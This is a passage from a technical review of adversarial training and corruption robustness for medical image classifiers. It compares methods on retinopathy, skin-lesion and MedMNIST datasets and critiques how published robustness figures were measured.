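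Dong and colleagues compared five kinds of adversarial training on two public collections. Messidor has 1,200 photographs of the back of the eye, labeled with four grades of diabetic retinopathy, and they used 960 of these photographs for training. ISIC 2017 has 2,750 dermatoscope images of skin lesions in three classes. They trained and tested with a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice the budget common in MedMNIST work.

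Each table cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. Wide-ResNet-28-10 is a large network, ResNet-18 is a medium one, and MobileNetV2 is a small one for phones. MPAdvT, a method by Xu and colleagues, varies the budget during training. HAT adds "helper" examples to preserve clean accuracy.

| Training | Messidor, Wide-ResNet | Messidor, ResNet-18 | Messidor, MobileNetV2 | ISIC, Wide-ResNet | ISIC, ResNet-18 | ISIC, MobileNetV2 |
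|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.7 / 0.0 | 50.0 / 0.0 | 48.5 / 0.0 | 69.6 / 0.0 | 60.0 / 0.1 | 57.3 / 0.0 |
| PGD | 57.9 / 41.5 | 46.7 / 28.3 | 44.9 / 24.2 | 62.4 / 31.8 | 52.0 / 20.9 | 50.6 / 23.2 |
| TRADES | 58.5 / 42.8 | 44.6 / 12.5 | 43.6 / 25.0 | 63.1 / 32.3 | 52.9 / 12.7 | 51.3 / 23.7 |
| MART | 56.6 / 40.3 | 42.5 / 36.7 | 40.8 / 26.8 | 61.8 / 33.8 | 49.6 / 14.0 | 49.2 / 25.3 |
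| MPAdvT | 59.2 / 43.7 | 47.3 / 29.8 | 45.6 / 27.0 | 63.7 / 34.0 | 52.8 / 22.5 | 52.8 / 25.5 |
| HAT | 61.2 / 43.9 | 46.7 / 1.7 | 46.1 / 27.5 | 65.2 / 34.7 | 57.1 / 12.5 | 53.7 / 27.3 |

PGD training gave the Wide-ResNet a robust accuracy of 41.5% on Messidor but lowered its clean accuracy by 5.8 points. The defence works better against smaller perturbations. Under AutoAttack on Messidor, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 35.0% at 4/255 and 45.8% at 1/255, compared with 6.7% for the undefended ResNet-18 at 1/255.

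No method in the table is clearly best. HAT has the highest robust accuracy on the Wide-ResNet and MobileNetV2, but on ResNet-18 it falls to 1.7% on Messidor. MART has the highest robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on Messidor and the lowest of the five for the Wide-ResNet. Many of the gaps are also too small to interpret. The Messidor test set has about 240 photographs, so a robust accuracy near 42% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the five methods on the Wide-ResNet differ by at most 3.6 points.

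Dong and colleagues conclude that robustness "correlates strongly with network capacity". Rodriguez and colleagues advised clinics to choose the smallest adequate network, but they tested undefended networks, so the two findings may not conflict. Adversarial training requires a network to fit each image together with all its permitted perturbations, which plausibly takes more capacity. The Wide-ResNet's advantage under attack comes partly from its higher clean accuracy, but with PGD training on Messidor it also kept a larger share of that accuracy, 72% compared with 54% for MobileNetV2.

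The mix of classes is a more serious problem. In Messidor as published, 546 of the 1,200 photographs show no retinopathy. If the test photographs have the same mix, a program that always predicts "no retinopathy" scores about 45% at every ε, more than any network in the table scores under attack. Ordinary moles make up roughly two-thirds of ISIC 2017, so always predicting "mole" would do about as well as the best defended networks do on clean images, and nearly twice as well as they do under attack.

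Adversarial training still improves accuracy under attack, since networks with standard training have almost none left. But the defended networks are not usable for diagnosis at a perturbation size of 8/255, and without balanced accuracies we cannot tell whether they still recognise disease under attack.

Xu and colleagues had reported much higher figures three years earlier. Standard adversarial training raised a melanoma classifier's accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 80.2%, MPAdvT raised it to 82.4%, and their version of MART raised it to 82.8%. The attack was PGD with only four steps at 4/255. For a retinopathy classifier, the same three methods reached accuracies under attack of 25.0%, 31.1% and 34.0%. The paper gives no clean accuracy for the defended networks, so any loss of accuracy on unperturbed images is unknown.

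The melanoma result may not show robustness. Xu and colleagues list clean accuracies for five other networks on the same task, and all five match whole numbers of correct answers out of 379, the size of the melanoma test set from the 2016 ISIC challenge. In that set, 304 lesions (80.2%) are benign, so a network that called every lesion benign would have scored exactly what standard adversarial training scored.

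That could be a coincidence, but another of their measurements supports the same interpretation. They showed the networks series of images with gradually changing blur, noise or tilt, and counted how often the prediction changed from one image to the next. For the undefended melanoma and retinopathy classifiers, it changed 9.5% and 12.4% of the time. After MPAdvT, both figures were 0.0%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but a network that gives nearly every image the same label would produce the same result.

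### Computing time and one-step training

Standard training runs each batch forward through the network once and backward once. Teymourian and colleagues count eleven forward and eleven backward passes for training with ten-step PGD, and twelve forward and eleven backward for TRADES. Thirty epochs on PathMNIST's 89,996 training images therefore take about 30 million image passes in each direction with PGD training, compared with 2.7 million with standard training.

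Testing is also slow. On Messidor, Dong and colleagues needed 22.6 seconds to generate PGD attacks and 738.6 seconds, or about twelve minutes, for AutoAttack. That running time is still too short to justify omitting AutoAttack on a small medical test set.

The obvious way to reduce computation is to train with FGSM, which needs only two forward and two backward passes. Teymourian and colleagues tested this and other fast methods on TissueMNIST at ε = 3/255 and PathMNIST at ε = 8/255. The table shows some of their results for an 18-layer network, in per cent, averaged over three runs. N-FGSM adds strong random noise before the single step, and SORA is their own method.

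| Training | TissueMNIST clean | TissueMNIST, FGSM | TissueMNIST, AutoAttack | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST, FGSM | PathMNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.5 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 88.2 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| FGSM | 51.8 | 81.4 | 0.0 | 36.5 | 80.8 | 0.4 |
| N-FGSM | 57.5 | 49.8 | 48.2 | 74.9 | 55.4 | 1.9 |
| SORA | 58.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 35.5 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 59.4 | 49.2 | 46.8 | 83.5 | 55.3 | 40.8 |
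| PGD, 10 steps | 57.8 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 77.6 | 57.6 | 50.7 |
| TRADES | 53.4 | 45.3 | 42.7 | 75.3 | 54.8 | 48.3 |

On TissueMNIST, the FGSM-trained network is more accurate on FGSM-attacked images (81.4%) than on clean ones, but its accuracy falls to 0.04% under AutoAttack. This failure is known as catastrophic overfitting. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns more generally that training on examples from one attack can overfit a network to that attack.

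Teymourian and colleagues attribute this failure to the single step of fixed size, which always lands at about the same distance from the clean image. The network can therefore lower its training loss by classifying correctly only at that distance. When they tested an FGSM-trained network for CIFAR-10 photographs with FGSM, it scored 91.3% at 5/255, but only 38.2% at 3/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. A robust network would not score lower at 3/255 than at 5/255, because the perturbation is smaller.

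SORA avoids this problem by varying the step size. It compares the loss gradients before and after the step. A long step is safe when the two agree, because the loss is then nearly linear. If they disagree, the loss surface is curved and a long step may overshoot the worst perturbation, so SORA shortens the steps in the next batch. Each pixel then moves by a random amount up to the current limit. FGSM training already computes nearly everything needed for the comparison, so SORA adds negligible computation.

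On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step size almost throughout, whereas on PathMNIST it kept adjusting the step size. Removing the adaptive step lowered its accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. A fast method that works on everyday photographs may therefore fail on tissue slides.

The PathMNIST column may overstate SORA's advantage. Teymourian and colleagues tuned SORA's settings on PathMNIST and did no further tuning for TissueMNIST, where N-FGSM was slightly more robust. N-FGSM also improves with tuning. Halving its step size on PathMNIST raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 18.8% to 37.1%, although the same change made it less robust on CIFAR-10.

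These shortcuts are largely unnecessary for most small medical datasets. One epoch of ten-step PGD training on RetinaMNIST's 1,080 images takes about 12,000 single-image forward passes and as many backward passes, far fewer than one epoch of standard training on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues themselves suggest multi-step training when computing demands are not a major concern. The shortcuts are more useful for large collections of images at 224×224 pixels and above.

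### Five networks on skin lesions

A recent comparison of defended skin lesion classifiers also shows the symptom of catastrophic overfitting. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Raj and Pradeepan (2025) trained five networks to separate benign from malignant lesions on 2,637 ISIC images and tested them on 660. They used ten-step PGD at 2/255 for training and tested at 4/255. They report that ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, kept 73.8% accuracy under attack, nearly 27 points more than the next best network.

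The paper appeared in a general computing journal, not a specialist one, and its results need careful reading. The test it labels AutoAttack includes only two of that suite's four attacks, APGD-CE and Square Attack. Each network was trained only once.

The last column of the table below was calculated from figures in the paper, which does not report it directly. The accuracy on 660 images gives the number of errors. The F1 score, which combines missed cancers and false alarms, equals 2T / (2T + errors), where T is the number of malignant lesions the network found. The test set has about 300 malignant lesions.

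| Network | Clean accuracy, standard → defended | Defended, under FGSM | Defended, under the two attacks | Malignant lesions found in clean images, standard → defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% → 82.3% | 81.2% | 73.8% | 279 → 262 |
| DenseNet121 | 89.6% → 70.2% | 85.6% | 47.0% | 260 → 112 |
| ResNet50 | 88.9% → 60.2% | 82.7% | 27.9% | 269 → 74 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% → 46.5% | 80.8% | 7.4% | 265 → 250 |
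| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% → 70.2% | 66.4% | 0.2% | 245 → 109 |

Three of the defended networks do better under FGSM than on clean images. Two of them, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B2, also have an area under the ROC curve below 0.5 on clean images, which means they tend to rate benign lesions as more suspicious than malignant ones. EfficientNet-B2 still finds most cancers, but only because it also classifies about 300 of the 360 benign lesions as malignant. Training seems to have gone wrong in these networks, so their scores are weak evidence about whether their architectures can be defended.

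Neethunath and colleagues credit ConvNeXt's large filters and transformer-style design for its lead. Another possible reason is that ConvNeXt is the only one of the five networks without batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside a network using averages recorded during training. If a network is trained only on perturbed images, those averages may not suit clean ones. Dong and colleagues cite work that improved medical networks by keeping separate averages for clean and perturbed images. Repeating the comparison with separate averages would show how much of the gap is due to architecture.

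### The missing MedMNIST tests

A limited search found no strong 2025 or 2026 evaluation of adversarial training on DermaMNIST, RetinaMNIST, OrganAMNIST or OrganCMNIST. The closest evaluation is by Mouton and colleagues, who measured balanced accuracies of 57% to 74% under AutoAttack at 4/255 on five other MedMNIST datasets, including OrganSMNIST.

Two 2026 papers attack models on some of the missing datasets, but neither fills the gap. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tests small networks on datasets including DermaMNIST and OrganAMNIST, using only FGSM and short PGD attacks. Average scores under attack are below 0.1 on both, and the paper warns against treating these tests as a comprehensive assessment.

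*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on OrganAMNIST for a defence that adds random noise to the input and to the network's internal features. An ordinary gradient attack on such a defence computes each gradient from one random draw of the noise, but the network then classifies the altered image with a different draw. A fair test has to average the gradient over many draws, so a high score under unmodified AutoAttack would not show that the defence works.

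### Small and unbalanced training sets

RetinaMNIST and Messidor each offer about a thousand training images. A simple calculation suggests why that may be enough for clean accuracy but not for robustness. Take a 28×28 grey image in which every pixel differs from the midpoint by 0.02 on average, upward in one class and downward in the other, with random variation of 0.2. The classifier estimates each pixel's weight by averaging n labelled training images. At ε = 4/255, its expected accuracy is:

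| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 18% |
| 100 | 98% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 72% |
| Unlimited | 99.7% | 73% |

Clean accuracy is close to its limit after 100 images, while robust accuracy needs about 1,000. Errors in the individual weights mostly cancel on a clean image, but an attacker exploits every weight, including those that are only estimation error. Real networks are far more complicated, and measuring this directly would require training the same network on progressively smaller portions of one medical dataset. But the calculation shows that good clean accuracy on a small dataset does not mean the dataset is large enough for adversarial training.

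Perturbed images can also serve as extra training data. Dong and colleagues trained a chest X-ray classifier on 8,000 images and measured the area under the ROC curve on a scale of 0 to 100. On clean images, standard training scored 71.0, PGD training at 8/255 scored 71.4, and PGD training at 4/255 scored 73.6. Dong and colleagues suggest that small perturbations add useful variety because X-rays look alike. Training at 4/255 was less robust, scoring 30.4 under PGD at 8/255, compared with 35.5 for training at 8/255.

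Multi-step training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Developers usually stop training at the peak, which they locate with validation images. RetinaMNIST has 120 of these and BreastMNIST has 78. If the true robust accuracy is 40%, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points with 120 images and 5.5 with 78, so an apparent peak may be mostly noise. Dong and colleagues trained for 100 rounds, using only 960 photographs for Messidor. If they kept the final weights, some of their figures may understate how well the methods can perform.

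Rare classes are at a particular disadvantage. When an image offers no usable evidence, a network minimises its average loss by outputting the class frequencies, so it predicts the most common class. Suppose that 67% of the training images are moles, as in DermaMNIST's test set, and 10% are a rarer lesion. The network should choose the rarer lesion over a mole only if the evidence raises its relative odds more than 6.7 times, or 1.9 on the logarithmic scale of the scores. A mole with no distinguishing features therefore leads by 1.9, and an attack that shifts the scores by 1.0 leaves it correctly labelled. The same attack can flip a rare lesion whose evidence contributes 2.5, because that lesion leads by only 0.6. Adversarial training adds to the imbalance because it discards weak evidence, which leaves the network more dependent on class frequencies.

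Measurements of this effect on medical images are scarce, since both Dong and colleagues and Teymourian and colleagues compare methods by overall accuracy. In the most extreme case, the collapsed TRADES networks on PathMNIST never identified eight of the nine tissue types. A milder case occurred in the skin lesion comparison, even with almost balanced classes. Adversarial training lowered ResNet50's clean accuracy by 29 percentage points, but the share of malignant lesions it identified fell from about 90% to 25%, while it still classified about 90% of the benign ones correctly.

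## Accuracy lost under adversarial training and stability gained under blur and noise

Adversarial training makes a network ignore nonrobust features. This disadvantages patients if those features carry diagnostic information, but may benefit them if the same features also become unreliable under ordinary blur and noise. Mouton and colleagues measured both effects on five MedMNIST datasets.

### What makes a feature nonrobust

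Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined the term for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature g is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y · g(x) > 0

It is robust if the agreement survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

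average of [ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y · g(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but nonrobust.

Suppose pneumonia X-rays of 28×28 pixels carry a faint checkerboard, with alternate pixels 0.01 brighter and 0.01 darker than average, and healthy X-rays carry the reverse pattern. Adding up all 784 pixels' deviations from average, with the sign flipped wherever the pneumonia pattern is darker, gives a score of +7.84 for pneumonia and −7.84 for healthy, which separates the two classes perfectly. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4/255 can move this score by 12.3 and reverse every diagnosis, so the feature is nonrobust.

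Random noise does much less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, or about 25 brightness steps, typically moves the score by √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 and flips the classification of about one image in 400. But a slight blur that averages each pixel with its neighbour erases the checkerboard completely. A feature that fails under attack may therefore withstand some kinds of ordinary degradation and not others, so its stability under each kind has to be measured.

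### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether medical images contain useful nonrobust features, Mouton and colleagues adapted an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues:

1. Train a network on the original images. They used WRN-16-8, a 16-layer convolutional network with wide layers.
2. Take each training image that it classifies correctly, pick a class at random, and run 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 until the network outputs that class.
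3. Store the perturbed image with the randomly picked class as its label.
4. Train a second network from random weights on these images alone, and test it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

The new training set would look to a radiologist like ordinary scans with random labels, because only the patterns the attack inserted match those labels. If the second network classifies real scans better than chance, real scans must contain similar patterns that predict the true class.

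It did better than guessing on all five datasets. Its balanced accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%.

These figures may overstate what nonrobust features contribute. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an attack toward a random class can also shift robust features slightly toward that class, and a new network may learn from that shift. Goh tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with a linear classifier restricted to provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the randomly relabelled images, compared with 10% for guessing and 88% for the original experiment's full network.

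Ilyas and colleagues also built a second dataset in which the new label depends on the old one. For example, all cats are labeled as dogs. Robust features then point to the wrong answer, and Goh found no leakage. The full network's accuracy was also lower, at 44%.

Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so leakage could explain part of the PathMNIST result. PneumoniaMNIST may be less affected because it has only two classes. If the target always differed from the true class, every label was swapped and the robust features were misleading. If the random draw could also return the true class, leakage could explain part of this result too.

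Researchers also disagree about what nonrobust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that these features are of little use to three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. This makes the features less likely to be undiscovered signs of disease, though a supervised classifier can still benefit from them.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead attribute the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two accounts with a toy network that compresses 100 inputs into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. Adversarial training made the network keep the 30 strong inputs and drop the 70 weak ones.

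The toy set-up almost guarantees that result. The attacks had an l2 length of roughly 1, about five times the largest value a weak input could take. The squared loss also made a weak input count 900 times less than a strong one, so ignoring it increased the network's loss very little. Real scans do not divide so cleanly into strong and weak inputs.

### The price on clean images and the gain on corrupted ones

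Mouton and colleagues trained the same architecture on 32×32 images with TRADES at 4/255 to obtain networks that rely mainly on robust features. They stopped training when accuracy on attacked validation images was highest. They tried between 12 and 32 combinations of training settings per dataset, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the lost accuracy. The table shows the balanced accuracy of the adversarially trained networks.

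| Dataset | Guessing | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 11% | 76.08% | 57.45% | 76% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 50% | 83.68% | 73.85% | 88% |
| OCTMNIST | 25% | 72.60% | 59.00% | 81% |
| OrganSMNIST | 9% | 73.71% | 67.88% | 92% |
| BreastMNIST | 50% | 74.75% | 64.79% | 87% |

A network that always gives the most common answer would have a balanced accuracy equal to the guessing rate, so it could not produce these results, though it could produce many of those on Messidor and ISIC. The weakest case is BreastMNIST, where robust accuracy is only 15 points above guessing, with a standard error of about 4 points on 156 test images.

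OrganSMNIST lost the least accuracy under attack, perhaps because organs differ in shape and position, which small pixel changes barely affect. PathMNIST, whose classes depend more on fine tissue texture, lost the most.

Adversarial training lowered clean balanced accuracy by 2 to 12 points, depending on the dataset. Mouton and colleagues then tested all the networks on MedMNIST-C, a set of artificially degraded copies of the MedMNIST test images, and averaged over the types of degradation. Here the adversarially trained networks did better on four of the five datasets, by 8 to 33 points. The two largest clean losses came with large gains:

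| Dataset | Clean, standard → adversarial training | Corrupted, standard → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.55% → 76.08% | 24.89% → 45.78% |
| OCTMNIST | 82.90% → 72.60% | 27.72% → 60.90% |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many scans are degraded. By the break-even formula from the first section, the adversarially trained network has higher average accuracy on OCTMNIST only if more than 10.30 / (10.30 + 33.18) = 24% of scans are as bad as a typical MedMNIST-C image. The threshold for PathMNIST is 37%. A clinic that rejects blurred scans and repeats them would probably stay below both thresholds.

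PneumoniaMNIST was the only dataset on which adversarial training did not improve accuracy on corrupted images. OrganSMNIST was tested with the same corruptions and did improve, so the choice of corruptions does not explain the difference. The network trained only on nonrobust features also performed well on corrupted PneumoniaMNIST images, so the nonrobust features of these X-rays seem to withstand most of the corruptions. If so, a network gains nothing by ignoring them.

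Doubling the budget to 8/255 slightly lowered the adversarially trained networks' clean accuracy and left the overall pattern unchanged.

### How MedMNIST-C degrades each image type

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, reviewed the faults that each kind of medical imaging tends to produce and wrote code to imitate them on the 224×224 test images. Every dataset gets JPEG compression and pixelation. The other corruptions depend on the image type:

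| Dataset | Further corruptions |
|---|---|
| DermaMNIST | Four kinds of noise; defocus, motion and zoom blur; higher and lower brightness and contrast; the dermatoscope's black corners; characters from a camera overlay |
| RetinaMNIST | Gaussian and speckle noise; defocus and motion blur; lower brightness and contrast |
| OCTMNIST | Speckle noise; defocus and motion blur; lower contrast |
| Organ CT and chest X-ray datasets | Four kinds of noise; Gaussian blur; higher and lower brightness, contrast and gamma (the brightness of the mid-tones) |
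| PathMNIST | Defocus and motion blur; higher and lower brightness and contrast; changed colour saturation; stain deposits; air bubbles |
| BreastMNIST | Speckle noise; motion blur; higher and lower brightness; lower contrast |

Each corruption has five severity levels. For example, brightness might increase by a factor of 1.1 at the first level and 1.9 at the fifth.

Di Salvo and colleagues tested five ImageNet-pretrained networks on all twelve datasets. On average, ResNet50's balanced accuracy fell from 75.4% on clean images to 56.2% on corrupted ones. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, fell only from 78.9% to 72.0%. Neither network was adversarially trained, so the choice of network can make a difference of the same order as the gains that Mouton and colleagues measured. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* also reports that a small transformer had the best overall results under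 corruption, although another network did better on PathMNIST.

### Training on corruptions without an attacker

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train any network specifically to withstand the MedMNIST-C corruptions, for example by training on altered copies of the images (data augmentation). They therefore did not test whether such training could produce the same stability without the loss of clean accuracy.

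Di Salvo and colleagues trained on images altered with their own corruptions. For each training image, they randomly picked one corruption or none, and a strength from level one to level five. In a stricter test, they left one whole category, such as blur or noise, out of training and tested on that category. For comparison, they ran RandAugment, a general-purpose method that randomly changes colour, contrast and sharpness.

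The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for a ResNet18 on corrupted images. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, multiplied here by 100. The last three columns show the points gained over training without augmentation.

| Dataset | No augmentation | RandAugment | Corruptions, tested category left out | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
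| DermaMNIST | 78.1 | +4.1 | +6.8 | +16.3 |
| RetinaMNIST | 70.8 | +3.2 | +3.2 | +8.5 |
| OrganAMNIST | 92.0 | +2.2 | +2.1 | +7.4 |
| OCTMNIST | 89.3 | +3.4 | +4.5 | +9.2 |
| PathMNIST | 92.5 | +4.3 | +3.2 | +7.2 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 84.7 | +8.7 | +7.9 | +12.6 |
| Average of all 12 | 84.1 | +3.9 | +4.0 | +9.2 |

More than half of the average gain disappears when the network wasn't trained on the tested category of corruption, and the remaining gain is no better than RandAugment's. Corruption training works very well against faults the developer foresaw but only moderately against others. Di Salvo and colleagues do not report how the augmented networks score on clean images, so it is unknown whether they also lose accuracy there.

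A ResNet18 trained by Shehu and colleagues had nearly the same clean balanced accuracy on PathMNIST as the standard network of Mouton and colleagues, 88.12% against 88.55%. On MedMNIST-C it averaged 79.11% accuracy, compared with 24.89% for the standard network and 45.78% for the adversarially trained one. The ResNet18 started from ImageNet weights and was trained with ordinary augmentation, including random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation, which resemble five of PathMNIST's eleven corruptions.

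However, the two tests probably differ in difficulty. Shehu and colleagues corrupted the images at 128×128 pixels and then shrank them to 28×28, so a blur nine pixels wide became about two pixels wide. Mouton and colleagues do not state the size of the images they corrupted. If they blurred the small images directly, the blur removed much more detail. The 79.11% is also plain accuracy, though PathMNIST's classes are balanced enough that this should account for only a few points.

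Data augmentation can give little protection against an artifact that developers didn't anticipate. In an experiment on OrganAMNIST, Cheung, Savine and colleagues (2025, *Improving Artifact Robustness for CT Deep Learning Models Without Labeled Artifact Images*) simulated ring artifacts, the circles that appear in a CT slice when detectors are slightly miscalibrated. A network trained on clean slices classified 38.7% of ringed slices correctly. Adding noisy and rotated slices to the training set raised this only to 48.6%, whereas training on ringed slices gave 99.9%.

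Domain adaptation, which trains on unlabelled ringed slices and penalises the network for features that reveal whether a slice has rings, scored 77.4%. A hospital could in principle do the same with unlabelled images from a new scanner. The exact figures are uncertain because training and test images may have overlapped. The networks scored 100.0% on clean test slices, whereas MedMNIST's makers measured 93.5% for ResNet-18.

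Adversarial training can be used without knowing the fault in advance, which could be its main advantage, but it improves accuracy under some faults and reduces it under others. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both improved accuracy on noisy photographs and many blurred ones, but reduced it under fog and changed contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

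The proposed reason is that both methods make a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse variations in brightness. Noise mostly alters fine detail, while fog and contrast changes alter the coarse variations. Five of OCTMNIST's six corruptions are compression, pixelation, noise or blur, so its 33-point gain may partly reflect a selection of corruptions that favours these methods. Scores for each corruption would show whether accuracy fell on low-contrast scans despite the average gain.

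Studies on photographs disagree about whether adversarial training improves robustness to corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that l-infinity adversarial training can strongly reduce it. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) finds that adversarial training works well, and better than training with simple Gaussian noise, if the developer chooses the perturbation budget well. A budget that suits attacks may be too large for corruptions, which could explain some of the disagreement.

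In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness to contrast changes in medical image classifiers. They trained networks on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound, then changed the contrast of the test images and measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the truth. Adversarial training alone left the networks sensitive to the change. Networks trained with contrast augmentation did better, as expected, because their training included the same kind of change.

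The combined method trains on attacked images and adds a penalty when the predictions for the clean, augmented and attacked versions of an image disagree. On X-rays, it handled the contrast change with no loss of clean accuracy, and under strong attacks it came within 3 to 5 points of adversarial training. On ultrasound, it lost some clean accuracy and never beat adversarial training under attack. The loss of accuracy that comes with robustness therefore varies with the task, so a developer has to measure it each time.

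All these corruptions are simulated. In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) tested plain noise augmentation on X-rays from other hospitals. Their classifier, trained on 509 images from one Spanish hospital network, distinguished COVID-19 from other pneumonia. Averaged over 31 runs, noise raised the AUC from 0.827 to 0.879 on American and German images but lowered it from 0.886 to 0.858 on images from the original source.

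This is the same kind of trade-off that Mouton and colleagues found, at a smaller scale and without an attacker. The test set from the original source had only 97 images, so the size of the loss is uncertain. When Mai and Hall took images of the two diseases from unrelated hospital networks, noise still helped, but a large performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals remained. A model trained on such data can score well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease, and noise does not remove that shortcut.

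These results make it likely that augmentation could provide a good part of Mouton's gain, but this remains uncertain because nobody has run both methods on the same corrupted MedMNIST images. Researchers could test it by training WRN-16-8 on all but one category of MedMNIST-C's corruptions, comparing it with the adversarially trained network on the omitted category, and repeating this for each category.

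### Probabilistic robustness

A corrupted test set contains particular copies of each image. Probabilistic robustness is the more general quantity behind it, the chance that a random change leaves the answer correct:

PR(x) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y, when δ is drawn at random from a stated distribution

If one permitted change in a million fools the model, the image has a PR of 0.999999 but contributes nothing to robust accuracy.

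An average PR of 90% can mean that the classifier fails on every image one time in ten, or that it always fails on one image in ten. The second case is worse for the affected patients, because repeating the scan would not help them. Researchers therefore also report the share of images whose individual PR exceeds a threshold such as 99%. They estimate PR by sampling random changes to an image, and 100 changes without an error show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%.

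Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to PathMNIST in July 2026. The ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 90.68% on clean images to 40.20% under motion blur, 62.84% under increased brightness, 66.03% under defocus and 77.03% under changed saturation. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but hardly better under motion blur, at 40.74%.

The study covers only one dataset, two convolutional networks and six kinds of corruption. It does not state how strong the corruptions were and includes no adversarially trained network. It shows that ordinary classifiers are fragile under blur, but does not show how to make them more robust.

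The scores may also overstate accuracy on the full test set. The study follows the protocol of an earlier benchmark, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which excludes images that the model misclassified before the disturbance. If the study also excludes them, ResNet-18 correctly classified only 0.9068 × 0.4020 = 36% of all test images under motion blur.

The same rule affects PRBench's main conclusion, that adversarial training brings probabilistic robustness (PR) "for free". The benchmark covers 229 models on seven datasets, none of them medical. The table below uses its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last three columns multiply the published PR by clean accuracy, which gives the share of all images that the network classifies correctly both before and after noise is added. The noise is uniform, and its limit is given as a fraction of the brightness range.

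| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.3% | not given | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

PGD training is best at every noise level by the published measure, but when all images are counted, training on Gaussian noise is clearly better at the two lower levels and equal at the highest. It also lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 11 for PGD training.

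### Whether to test the worst case or the typical case

The argument for testing on typical degradation is that, in practice, it can change a scan by more than an adversarial budget allows. At an edge where brightness jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, blur can shift a pixel by 0.3, which is 19 times a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy at 4/255 doesn't cover such an image. The adversarially trained PathMNIST network of Mouton and colleagues scored 57.45% under AutoAttack but only 45.78% under MedMNIST-C. Ordinary degradation thus lowered its accuracy more than the supposed worst case did, so a hospital would be wrong to treat 57% as a safe minimum.

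Typical-case testing has the opposite weakness, since its result depends on the distribution the tester chooses. The OrganAMNIST networks trained on noise and rotation would have passed any test of noise and rotation but failed on rings. Averages can also hide rare failures, which may be concentrated in one disease or scanner. The worst-case search that Carlini and colleagues recommend can help find these, though only within its small budget.

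Good performance in typical cases also doesn't make a network robust to an attacker who chooses the perturbation. The CIFAR-10 network trained on uniform noise kept 99% of its correct answers under noise of up to 0.03 but none under AutoAttack.

A hospital choosing software is certain to encounter degraded scans but will rarely face attacks, so corruption tests are a better guide to everyday accuracy than adversarial tests. Robust accuracy matters more where somebody could profit from a false reading. Tests on images from other hospitals deserve more weight than either, because real differences between laboratories may not resemble simulated ones. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 large pathology models against real variation in laboratory procedures and scanners, and found robustness deficits in all of them.

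## Defences by architecture, input cleaning and detection, and how they fare under stronger attacks

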